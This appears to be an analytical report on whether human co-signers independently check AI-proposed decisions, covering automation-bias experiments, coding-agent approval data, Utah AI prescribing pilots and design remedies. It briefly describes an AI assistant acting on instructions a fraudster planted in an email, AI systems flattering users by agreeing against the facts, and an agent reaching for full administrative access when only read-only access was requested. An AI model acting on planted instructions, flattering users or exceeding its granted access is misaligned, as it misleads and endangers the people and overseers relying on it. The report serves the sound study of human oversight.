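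Loafing mainly makes a co-signer less likely to notice the error, while deference makes a co-signer who has noticed it less likely to object. Telling the loafing officer that it is safe to object won't help, because that officer hasn't noticed the error. The officer needs a reason to look, and in Cymek's experiments the prospect of individual feedback was reason enough.

The same feedback might do nothing for the deferring officer, who has already done the checking, and it could make matters worse. If it comes from the chief executive, the officer has another reason to agree with them. If it counts how often the officer's decision matched the system's, the officer will learn to match the system. The deferring officer needs grounds for trusting their own judgement, or protection from the consequences of saying no.

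An employer could try to find out which problem it has by logging whether co-signers open the evidence before they approve. Someone who never opens it may be loafing or may trust the system. But the employer can't tell from a log whether someone who opened the evidence understood it. For example, the students who missed the robot's errors had uncovered nearly all of every board.

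## Do people defer to a confident AI as they do to a senior colleague?

People usually follow an AI's advice about as readily as another person's, and sometimes more so. But in nearly every experiment the other person was an equal. The results are therefore good evidence of how much people trust an AI's judgement, but weak evidence of whether they would defer to it as they might to a boss.

### A reputation for reliability

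The closest test comes from West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets to decide whether aircraft on a screen were friendly or hostile by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. The cadets had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could then keep their answer or change it.

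Kahn and colleagues also varied how reliable they said the source was. In "high-confidence" trials, they told cadets that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task. In "low-confidence" trials, they said the testing and training were still going on. "Confidence" therefore meant the source's reputation, not its tone. This reputation was unrelated to the source's accuracy, because the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation was right.

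| Source of the advice | Cadets changed their answer | Civilians changed their answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.5% of trials | 12.1% |
| Human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| High stated reliability | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Low stated reliability | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source had a good reputation, a difference too large to be chance. They changed them about as often for an AI as for an analyst, and the small gap could easily be chance.

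The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. They did the task in 2022, before most people had used a modern chatbot, as part of a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries. Neither the type of source nor its reputation had a significant effect on them, but both did in the full survey.

The comparisons in the table are more trustworthy than the absolute rates, because elsewhere the paper reports overall rates of changed answers of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians. These are about twice the table's rates, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

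If co-signers resemble the cadets, an employer's assurance that a system has passed extensive tests may influence them more than the fact that it is a machine. But the experiment didn't test deference to rank. The researchers presented the analyst as a member of the cadet's team, and cadets faced no penalty for ignoring the advice. They might have responded differently to a colonel.

The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people followed wrong advice from the AI. Cadets did so in 3.9% of trials (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). The trial totals match the number of easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. In the easier trials where the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Neither set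 includes the harder trials, in which the researchers hid part of the aircraft and nobody could check the advice.

Even the higher rates understate how often people who were right abandoned their answer, because the rates include people whose first answer was wrong. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the easier trials were about as accurate, cadets abandoned a right answer roughly one time in nine when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about one time in three.

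The civilians had good reason to defer, since 52% is hardly better than tossing a coin. Kahn and colleagues think military training may have made the cadets less prone to error, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The two groups also did the task three years apart, and the cadets knew more about AI.

### Equals, supervisors and robots

Other recent experiments have found a clearer preference for AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes, and then answered again. In one of the four experiments, participants trusted language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

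The human advisers were other participants with no special expertise. The questions were hard, and students choosing between two options in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Some human advisers were confused, and one persuaded a participant of the right answer with mistaken reasoning. Much of the AI's advantage may therefore come from arguing better. An experienced colleague might have done at least as well as the AI.

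Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted an always-right model 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-right model persuaded them 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, though Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

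This is a problem for a co-signer, who may not learn for weeks, if at all, that a payment went to a fraudster. A first officer usually finds out within minutes whether an approach worked, although a safe landing doesn't prove that the captain's decision was sound.

People can like an AI's advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), 572 participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of adviser changed how much they gave. Perhaps people are harder to persuade about how to spend their own money than about a physics puzzle.

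An instruction also differs from advice. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) tested whether 977 people would obey a pointless rule. Participants watched 20 coins, worth ten cents each, disappear from a screen at one a second, and could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait for a signal before pressing, which cost them $1.20, and nobody enforced it. 64.3% obeyed when told that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 63.9% obeyed when told that another online worker had.

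Neither source had any rank, so the match may show only that many people follow rules wherever they come from. To test authority, the experiment would need a human rule-setter with some standing.

Experiments with robots come closer to testing this. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014) describes one in which an experimenter kept urging people to continue with a task. 86% continued for the full 80 minutes when the experimenter was a man in a lab coat, compared with 46% when it was a 58-centimetre robot with a childlike voice. More recently, Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University in Poland compared a human supervisor with a humanoid robot. According to ScienceBlog, 75% of participants obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot, and people worked more slowly and less effectively for the robot.

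Robots can still influence people as advisers. In 2024 the University of California, Merced reported that about two-thirds of participants let a robot change their minds in simulated life-or-death decisions. The researchers had warned them that its advice could be wrong, and it was in fact random. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* describes another experiment, in which a robot was more persuasive when it was introduced as a peer than as an authority. The researcher suggested that people didn't see the robot as a legitimate authority.

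These experiments suggest that people accept a machine's opinion more readily than its orders. But experiments with small humanoid robots are a poor guide to how people would treat software that their employer had put in charge of payments.

### Does it matter how certain the AI sounds?

A captain's certainty seems to have helped keep other crew members from pressing their doubts at Tenerife and on Air Florida 90. An AI can sound just as certain, and its tone is a poor guide to whether it is right.

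*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured how often language models hedged, or expressed doubt about an answer. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones, at 64.0% compared with 40.2%. But a reader who checked only the hedged answers would still have missed about three-quarters of the errors.

If someone picked one right and one wrong answer at random and used the amount of hedging to guess which was wrong, they would succeed only 56% of the time, counting ties as half a success.

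Earlier research cited in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that words like "definitely" and "obvious" raise trust even in wrong answers, while "might" and "perhaps" lower it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) raises a similar concern about languages other than English.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of an AI hedging only when it was wrong. The researchers added hedges to exactly the messages they knew were wrong. Acceptance of the wrong messages fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the right ones fell from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. People used the hedges sensibly but still accepted a third of the messages that carried a reliable warning.

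No real system can identify exactly which of its messages are wrong. When the researchers used the AI's own measure of uncertainty to place the hedges, 29 fell on wrong messages and 13 on right ones, and people became less sure of those right ones too. If the AI hedged every message, the hedges would be useless because the co-signer would soon stop noticing them.

Fluency is harder to study than hedging because a fluent answer usually also gives more reasons. The nearest evidence is from Jones and colleagues, who compared a conversation with the AI to a one-line statement of its answer. The conversation was much more persuasive, and flattery was the tactic most often associated with success. Participants who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted best.

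### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

A co-signer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good decision. Researchers call this algorithm aversion when the decision comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

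In their own experiment, Kahn and colleagues report aversion in 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, far above the rates at which people followed the AI into an error. They counted a trial as aversion if the AI was right and the person didn't change their answer. Judging by the totals, they seem to have included people whose answer was already right, so the figures don't mean that people turned down nearly half of all good advice.

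Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, provide a better measure. They told 192 people that an AI was usually but not always right. Each person answered four hard questions on law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), first alone and then after questioning the AI. The AI's own answers were right on three of the four.

Talking to the AI raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%. They would have reached 75% by accepting its answer every time. People moved towards the AI's answer even when it was wrong. On average, the odds they gave to its answer rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong.

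The overall score doesn't show how often participants made each kind of mistake. The AI was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. Since they scored 71% overall, they must also have wrongly answered about 100 questions that the AI got right.

Twenty of the 72 weren't really catches, because the AI argued for the right answer during the conversation, despite having got it wrong when the researchers first asked. There were only 40 cases in which participants exposed a contradiction or worked out the answer from what the AI told them.

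More time didn't solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers could spend about 20 minutes researching each question online, without chatbots. They scored 73% or 74%, depending on the group, while the AI again scored 75%. After their research they were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

Most of these participants were not experts in the subjects, so professionals might do better. Still, the results show that a co-signer who often refuses isn't necessarily doing the job well. But rejecting a good payment usually causes a delay, while approving a fraudulent one can lose all the money. A co-signer who spoiled 100 good decisions and corrected 72 bad ones could therefore be well worth having if the 72 were much more serious.

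### Are sceptics and experts better at it?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied which reviewers catch an AI's errors. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

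People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures and let more wrong ones through. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites this as evidence of automation bias. But the extra work also made people less likely to change figures that were already right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for other factors.

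The effort of objecting therefore discouraged both mistaken and sound objections. Many sign-off systems also discourage objections, because approving takes one click while refusing requires a written explanation. Whether this does harm depends on how often the AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. The experiment favoured sceptics, however, because the AI was wrong in four of the seven scored tables.

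The share of a co-signer's objections that are correct depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose a co-signer objects to 80% of wrong proposals and 5% of right ones. If four in seven proposals are wrong, as in the experiment, about 96% of the co-signer's objections will be correct. If the AI is wrong once in 200 proposals, the same co-signer will see five wrong proposals in every 1,000. They will object to four of those and to about 50 good ones, so only about one objection in 13 will be correct. Colleagues who found the co-signer perceptive when the AI was often wrong will then find them obstructive, even though the co-signer's behaviour hasn't changed.

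Reviewers who first saw three wrong figures were no more careful afterwards than those who first saw three right ones, perhaps because nobody told them which figures had been wrong. Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers had no effect either.

Knowledge mattered more. Participants caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the accounting rules. A motivated co-signer who doesn't know the subject may still approve a plausible error.

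Experts seem less prone to automation bias, at least on familiar work. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared experiments that reached different conclusions about this bias. Many of the experiments that found it used crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Three experiments that gave experts tasks from their own jobs found much weaker evidence of it. All four experiments that found no bias also tested experts on familiar tasks.

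This pattern appears across a handful of experiments rather than in a direct comparison of experts and novices on the same task. Exceptions include airline pilots, who have shown automation bias in simulators, and a group of doctors and medical students, most of whom didn't notice when the diagnostic AI they worked with got worse. Experts are more likely to catch an error only if they check for one.

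### Three people who can say no

People can approve a bad decision for reasons other than trust in the other party's judgement. The table compares the typical position of a first officer with those of a co-signer for an AI system and a co-signer for a senior principal, though some workplaces will differ.

| | First officer | Co-signer for an AI | Co-signer for a senior principal |
|---|---|---|---|
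| Power to stop the decision | Can object, call a go-around or take control, but silence lets the flight continue | Can withhold approval, and silence usually blocks the decision | Can withhold approval, but the principal may find another signer |
| Penalty for refusing | The captain's displeasure, and sometimes damage to a career | None from the AI, but managers may dislike delays | The principal may control pay, promotion or the job itself |
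| Who supplies the information | The first officer's own instruments and radio, much of it shared with the captain | Often the AI, including a summary of its own reasons | Often the principal's staff, with some facts kept confidential |
| Number of requests | A few major decisions per flight | Possibly hundreds a day | Usually few |
| Response to an objection | Short, and sometimes dismissive | Immediate, fluent and patient, whether or not it is right | Reasons, irritation or an order |

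Both co-signers formally have more power than the first officer, but the co-signer for an AI can lose it through a small change in the software. Ziadeh and Knoche reproduce a well-known ten-level scale of automation. At level five, the computer acts only if a person approves. At level six, it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. A co-signer who says nothing therefore no longer stops the decision at level six, and is in much the same position as a silent first officer.

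An AI can't punish a refusal, but a manager may count how many requests each co-signer clears and question those who are slow. A co-signer may then approve a doubtful payment to please the manager, and the log would look the same as if they had trusted the AI. The experiments on AI advice couldn't measure how common this is, because their participants had no manager to please.

The co-signer for an AI usually has the least information. A first officer can read the airspeed indicator whatever the captain believes. But if an AI's summary doesn't mention that a supplier changed its bank details last week, the co-signer may have no reason to object. Kahn and colleagues left their harder trials out of the error rates because people who can't see the relevant evidence can't check the advice.

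A co-signer who sees only the summary could be brave, alert and sceptical and still approve the payment, so it would be misleading to call this deference. Someone co-signing for a senior person can have the same problem. For instance, a chief executive might say that a payment relates to a secret acquisition. That may be true, and the co-signer may have no right to see the documents.

A co-signer who reviews 300 requests in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If one request in 200 is wrong, they will see an average of 1.5 bad requests a day. At that error rate, about 8% of the co-signer's objections in the earlier example were correct, compared with 23% of the hypothetical first officer's disagreements with the captain. Co-signers who learn from experience will therefore come to doubt their own objections.

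A senior principal sends fewer requests, so the co-signer has more time for each one, but each refusal is also more noticeable. Refusing the chief executive's only payment request of the month stands out more than refusing three payments out of 300.

The biggest difference may be that someone can keep questioning an AI without annoying it, whereas the first officer at Lubbock gave up after one dismissal. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, this helped some participants, who exposed contradictions by asking the same thing in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that the method may stop working as AI systems become more consistent, because a system can be consistent and still be wrong.

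An AI's patience also has drawbacks. It can produce a persuasive answer to a sound objection as quickly as to a foolish one, and the co-signer may give in because they have run out of replies. The AI can also give in too easily. Bengio and colleagues note that AI systems often produce answers that fit a user's stated preferences instead of the facts. If a co-signer mistakenly says that a correct invoice looks wrong, the AI may agree and change it. An AI's agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an objection was right than a captain's, because a captain who gives way has usually had to reconsider.

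### Requests with a principal's backing

In practice, the two co-signing jobs may merge. Suppose a chief executive's AI assistant tells a finance officer, "The chief executive has approved this payment and wants it sent today." The officer now has the disadvantages of both jobs, because the information comes from an AI, there may be many such requests, and refusing one could annoy the person who decides the officer's pay.

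The chief executive may have studied this payment and approved it, or may have told the assistant months ago to handle all payments of this kind and know nothing about this one. The assistant may also have misread an email, or acted on instructions that a fraudster planted in one. The message could be the same in each case, and the finance officer can't tell which happened without asking the chief executive. The nurses who took telephone orders from the unknown "Dr Smith" had a similar problem, because they had only the caller's word for his authority.

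Even a real approval from the chief executive may add little if it was based on the assistant's summary. The officer sees two parties in favour of the payment, but only the assistant has examined the facts, and the chief executive would have missed anything the summary left out. The officer may then feel less need to check the payment, even though nobody else has checked it.

No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to an AI's request when a superior backs it. Kahn and colleagues mention a related case, in which standing procedures tell military personnel to trust an AI more than its accuracy justifies. They leave this case to future experiments with teams, and they blame any resulting errors on the senior officers who wrote the procedures.

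The nearest existing evidence comes from experiments by Dvorak and colleagues (2025), summarised by Suri and colleagues, in which people played games of trust, bargaining and cooperation. When ChatGPT made the decisions for one of the players, there was less trust, fairness and cooperation than when two people played each other. This suggests that people don't treat an AI exactly as they would treat the person it represents. But the players were strangers of equal standing, and people might respond very differently to an AI assistant acting for a chief executive.

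The officer could find it easier to object, because they can blame the software. Saying "I think the assistant has used the old bank details" doesn't accuse the chief executive of anything. But objecting could also be harder, because the officer is delaying something the chief executive apparently wants, and may not be able to find out from the assistant how much the chief executive knows.

An experiment could separate these effects by giving people requests from an AI or a human assistant, with or without a superior's approval, and planting errors in some of the requests. Refusing would need to have a real consequence, such as a lower rating from the superior. The researchers would also need to check whether each person noticed the error before signing, to distinguish deference to the superior from careless checking.

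## Which arrangements keep a co-signer's judgement independent?

A co-signer is most likely to judge independently if they reach a view from their own evidence before seeing the AI's answer. In the best-documented cases from 2026, the AI instead presents a finished decision for a person to approve.

### How people sign off on AI work in 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's text as of July 2026, gives people who oversee high-risk AI systems the formal power to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. It doesn't specify how much time they should have for each decision or what happens to someone who keeps refusing. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these requirements to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

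The Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a face-recognition match may not ensure two independent judgements. According to the recital that explains the rule, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both people can work for the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. A colleague who checks after the operator may already know what the operator concluded.

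The most detailed figures on everyday approvals come from coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask permission before each command. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure doesn't show how often users approve something they should have refused.

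Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). In August 2026 Anthropic made this check the default for many users, who no longer approve each command. Anthropic benefits if its product interrupts people less. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so real users may be more careful.

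Adding the testers' judgement to the automated check would have caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of them. Some commands may look harmless to both software and people.

In Utah, regulators are treating human approval as a temporary stage. On 5 October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot programme in which an AI prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes its three stages. Another company, Legion, has a similar plan for renewing prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

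| | Nolla Health | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the prescription goes out | First 100 patients, with two physicians independently reviewing each case | First 250 requests, with one physician reviewing each |
| Review afterwards | Every case for up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Next 1,000 requests |
| Sampling | 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | A random sample each month |
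| Agreement with physicians needed to move on | 95% | Over 98%, then over 99% |

Nolla also needs the state's written approval and a record free of serious adverse events before each move. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged plans make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

A less obvious weakness of the agreement target is that physicians who defer to the AI also count as agreeing with it. Suppose the AI gets one prescription in ten wrong and physicians never object to a correct one. If they catch every error, they will agree with the AI 90% of the time, which is too low for Nolla's pilot to move on to lighter supervision. If they miss half the errors, they will agree 95% of the time, and the pilot will move on. Nolla's use of two independent physicians in the first stage should make this less likely.

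With so few patients, the target of no serious adverse events is also easy to meet by luck. An AI that seriously harmed 3% of patients would have about a 5% chance of harming none of the first 100. But acne is a low-risk condition to start with, and Nolla's medical adviser says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand.

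### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

One remedy is to have co-signers record their own decision before they see the AI's answer. With no answer to confirm, they have to examine the case itself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit software, cites earlier research in which this practice reduced people's over-reliance on AI.

Recording the first decision also lets an employer measure deference. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes a common measure, which is how often people start with the right answer and then switch to the AI's wrong one. Answering first doesn't remove deference entirely. The cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues answered first and still abandoned roughly one correct answer in nine when the AI contradicted it.

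The largest body of evidence comes from breast screening. Two readers examine each breast X-ray (mammogram) and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. In England the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, compared about 380,000 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision with about 740,000 whose second reader could.

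When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. Second readers may have paid more attention to a recall because it is unusual, as first readers clear about 95% of women.

Centres recalled slightly fewer women when the software hid the first reader's decision from the second (3.96% compared with 4.16%), and the number of cancers found did not clearly change. Hiding the decision may not explain the drop, because first readers in this group also recalled fewer women, and they had no earlier decision to see. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study with a clearer benefit, in which screening detected 83% of cancers when the decision was hidden and 76% when it was visible. Hiding it also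 led to more biopsies of harmless tissue. Unlike the English centres, the Dutch programme did not send disagreements to a third reader.

Seniority also seems to matter. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) reports on 11 readers in Scotland who could choose to look at the first reader's opinion when they read second. They agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. This looks like an authority gradient, but a reader may also have good reason to trust a more experienced colleague.

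The main drawback of having co-signers decide before they see the first decision is that two people do the same work. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covered 99,013 mammograms, first readers found 616 cancers. Second readers who did not know the first decision found another 82, but they also recalled 530 more women who turned out not to have cancer. That is about 1,200 extra readings for each extra cancer found. This may be worthwhile in medicine, but companies would not do it for every £50 expense claim. For payments, the co-signer could do less work by writing down only the amount and bank account they expect to see.

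### Evidence the AI did not select

Deciding first helps little if the co-signer has only the AI's summary to go on. In an older Utah pilot, an AI made by Doctronic recommends prescription renewals, and a physician must approve each one. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals in the first five months, based on the information the AI had gathered. For the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as lab results.

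Encouragingly, the physicians noticed when something was missing, but that isn't always possible. If the AI fails to ask about a new medicine the patient is taking, the file may still look complete. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the reviewing physicians were Doctronic's own, and that the state has started an independent review.

Co-signers need direct access to original records. For a payment, these would include the contract, proof of delivery and the bank details the company already holds. The evidence for this is indirect. In the experiments with nurses and simulated trains, people caught more errors when they checked independently, but neither experiment tested whether it matters who chooses the evidence.

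A co-signer needs these records even when the AI explains its answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. A co-signer who can open the 2024 contract can easily check the explanation "This account matches the one in the 2024 contract", but a page of reasons for paying early is much harder to check.

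Wider access takes time and may expose confidential information, so the company may need to choose a co-signer who can see the documents.

### Fewer requests, with some planted errors

People may pay more attention to a few important requests than to many small ones. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to run commands, but 39% of the agent's plans for what it will do. Attention may not explain the whole gap, since users might reject a plan simply to improve it. But the testers' decline over a session also suggests that frequent requests wear people down. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

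An employer could let software clear routine requests and send the rest to a co-signer. If software cleared 270 of 300 daily requests, the co-signer would have 16 minutes for each of the other 30, instead of about a minute and a half.

The co-signer's objections would also be right more often. In the earlier example, where one request in 200 was wrong, only about one objection in 13 was correct. If the software cleared nine in ten requests but still sent the co-signer 89% of the wrong ones, about two in five objections would be correct. That should make it easier for co-signers to trust their doubts, and for colleagues to take those doubts seriously.

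People may never see the errors that the software clears. If the same AI proposes the payments and decides which ones need a human, a single fault could cause it to propose a wrong payment and clear it without human review.

Even after filtering, most requests will be correct, so the employer could deliberately add some wrong ones and tell each co-signer how many they caught. This would give co-signers practice at finding errors and the individual feedback that restored people's effort in Cymek's experiments. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands, it changed only the text on the testers' screens, so approving one ran nothing dangerous. Its study measured only how many testers caught the command, so it doesn't show whether feedback would have helped.

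Planted errors take working time, and a small number gives only a rough measure. If a co-signer catches 14 out of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Co-signers may also learn to recognise the planted cases without getting better at spotting real fraud.

### Refusals that cost the co-signer less

A co-signer who finds a problem must still be willing to refuse. An employer can help by having someone other than the executive behind the request decide the co-signer's pay and promotion. No study seems to have measured how much this changes what co-signers do, although airline crews who stayed silent often gave fear of punishment as a reason. This arrangement also protects co-signers who refuse without good reason, so someone outside the executive's control needs to review refusals.

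Refusing to sign should also take little effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that reviewers corrected fewer of an AI's errors when correcting them took extra work. A co-signer could object in one line and explain later, though this will probably produce more mistaken objections.

An organisation's rules and training influence how much people trust a machine. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the US Army's way of running its Patriot missiles favoured the system's judgement, while the US Navy's way of running its AEGIS ships favoured the human's. The two weapons systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules.

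A co-signer's refusal achieves little if the action goes ahead anyway. An equivalent of the airlines' go-around rule would halt the action until the co-signer withdraws the objection or a third person settles it. The third person should be independent of both the AI and the executive who wants the action. Similarly, in English breast screening, another reader or a group settles disagreements.

Stopping is useful only if it is safer than continuing. A company can usually hold a payment overnight, but stopping a software update halfway through could leave a hospital's records unusable.

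Employers also need to review approvals, because a wrong approval may go unnoticed for months, while a refusal attracts attention by stopping something. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) says that when the AI and a physician disagree, the case goes to further review and receives a risk score. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no disagreements rated above "minor-to-moderate risk". Reviewing only disagreements can't reveal errors that the AI and the physician both missed.

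Reviewing a random sample of approvals can reveal such errors, but slowly. If five of 1,000 approved payments are wrong, a 10% sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer must then spot the error, preferably without knowing what the co-signer decided. Random samples are better for estimating how often co-signers miss errors than for stopping any particular error, so an employer might review every large payment.

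### NASA's proposal for automated teammates

Some NASA researchers and their colleagues want to extend crew resource management to automation. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues argue that automation should be able to evaluate options people suggest, explain its own suggestions and compare the alternatives. For example, if a passenger falls ill, the automation can calculate the fuel needed to reach each airport, but the pilot may know more about the local hospitals. The pilot could enter an airport and see the predicted arrival time, fuel use and risk.

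They also propose "working agreements", which set out in advance who does what and when the automation must ask. A company could let its AI pay known suppliers up to £10,000, for example, but require a person to approve any payment to a new bank account. This would reduce the number of requests without leaving the AI to decide each time which ones a person should see.

The paper describes a design but doesn't test whether crews would catch more errors with it. Shively and colleagues also partly address the opposite problem of getting people to listen to a machine that is right. They suggest that automation could adapt how it communicates to suit each person. That might help a pilot who ignores a valid warning, but it could make it harder for a co-signer to refuse a bad payment.

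Their idea of a briefing between people and automation seems more useful for co-signers. A good captain tells the first officer in advance when to call for a go-around. Similarly, an AI could say before presenting its argument, "I have not confirmed the new bank details. Do not approve this until someone has."

### A £2 million payment

Suppose an AI assistant proposes paying £2 million to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. The assistant says the chief executive has approved the payment and wants it sent today. In an ordinary system, the finance officer sees a summary, a low risk rating and an "approve" button.

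In a better system, the officer reads the contract and delivery records before seeing the AI's proposal. The officer writes down that the company owes £2 million and should pay it into the account named in the contract. When the proposal appears, it has the same amount but a different account.

The officer then calls the supplier, using the number in the contract because a fraudster could have put a different one on the new invoice. The officer also asks the chief executive two questions: "Did you approve this payment?" and "Did you check the new account?" If the chief executive answers yes to the first and no to the second, the approval is real but isn't evidence that the new account belongs to the supplier.

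If the supplier doesn't answer, the payment is held. The chief executive can argue for sending it, but the head of the board's audit committee decides, because the chief executive has no say over that person's job. The officer's objection and a record of what the officer checked are kept on file, so that a later reviewer can judge whether the objection was reasonable.

At 5% annual interest, holding £2 million for a day costs about £274. If fraud would lose the whole amount and the delay would expose it, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of fraud is above about 1 in 7,300. An unexplained change of bank account is probably enough to justify the wait. If missing today's deadline would cost £100,000, the chance would need to be above 5%, and the officer's decision would be harder.

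These checks might take an hour, which is reasonable for £2 million but not for £200. They would also fail if someone had altered the contract record, because the account the officer wrote down would then match the fraudulent one.

### What if the AI is usually right?

The finance officer could compare two account numbers without any special expertise. But if an AI is usually right and a co-signer can't judge its reasoning, deferring will normally raise the co-signer's average accuracy, as it would have for the participants tested by Recchia and colleagues. In the Scottish screening study, pairs of readers who agreed more often found about as many cancers, even though less experienced readers seemed to rely on their colleagues. (The study didn't count cancers that appeared between screenings, so it could have missed some harm.)

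A co-signer who is less accurate than the AI can still be useful if an objection starts an investigation rather than overriding the AI. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of decisions and the co-signer on 85%, and their mistakes are independent. Out of 1,000 decisions, 10 go wrong if the AI's choice always stands, and 150 if the co-signer's does. If a third person investigates every disagreement and always finds the right answer, only 1.5 go wrong on average.

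This requires 157 investigations, or about 18 for each error prevented. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, preventing one error would take about 177 investigations. That could be worthwhile for payments of £2 million but not for small ones. The calculation also assumes that someone is competent to investigate. For the most difficult decisions, there may be nobody who can judge the AI's reasoning better than the co-signer can.

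Defenders of human sign-off can reply that the co-signer doesn't need to follow all the reasoning. The co-signer can check whether the right person authorised the action, whether it serves the purpose that person had in mind, and whether it is reversible. Anthropic describes a supporting case in which someone asked its agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. A reviewer wouldn't need to understand how the agent arrived at this to see that it went far beyond the request.

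But an automated check caught this mistake, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a command that was clearly dangerous. So even when a check is easy enough for a person to do, people may often skip it and software may do it better.

A person may be most useful for facts that the AI's records don't contain. The finance officer can ask the chief executive what they approved and may learn that the company cancelled the project yesterday. Software could help with authorisation by requiring a secure signature from the chief executive, but a signature doesn't show that they understood the payment or still want it.

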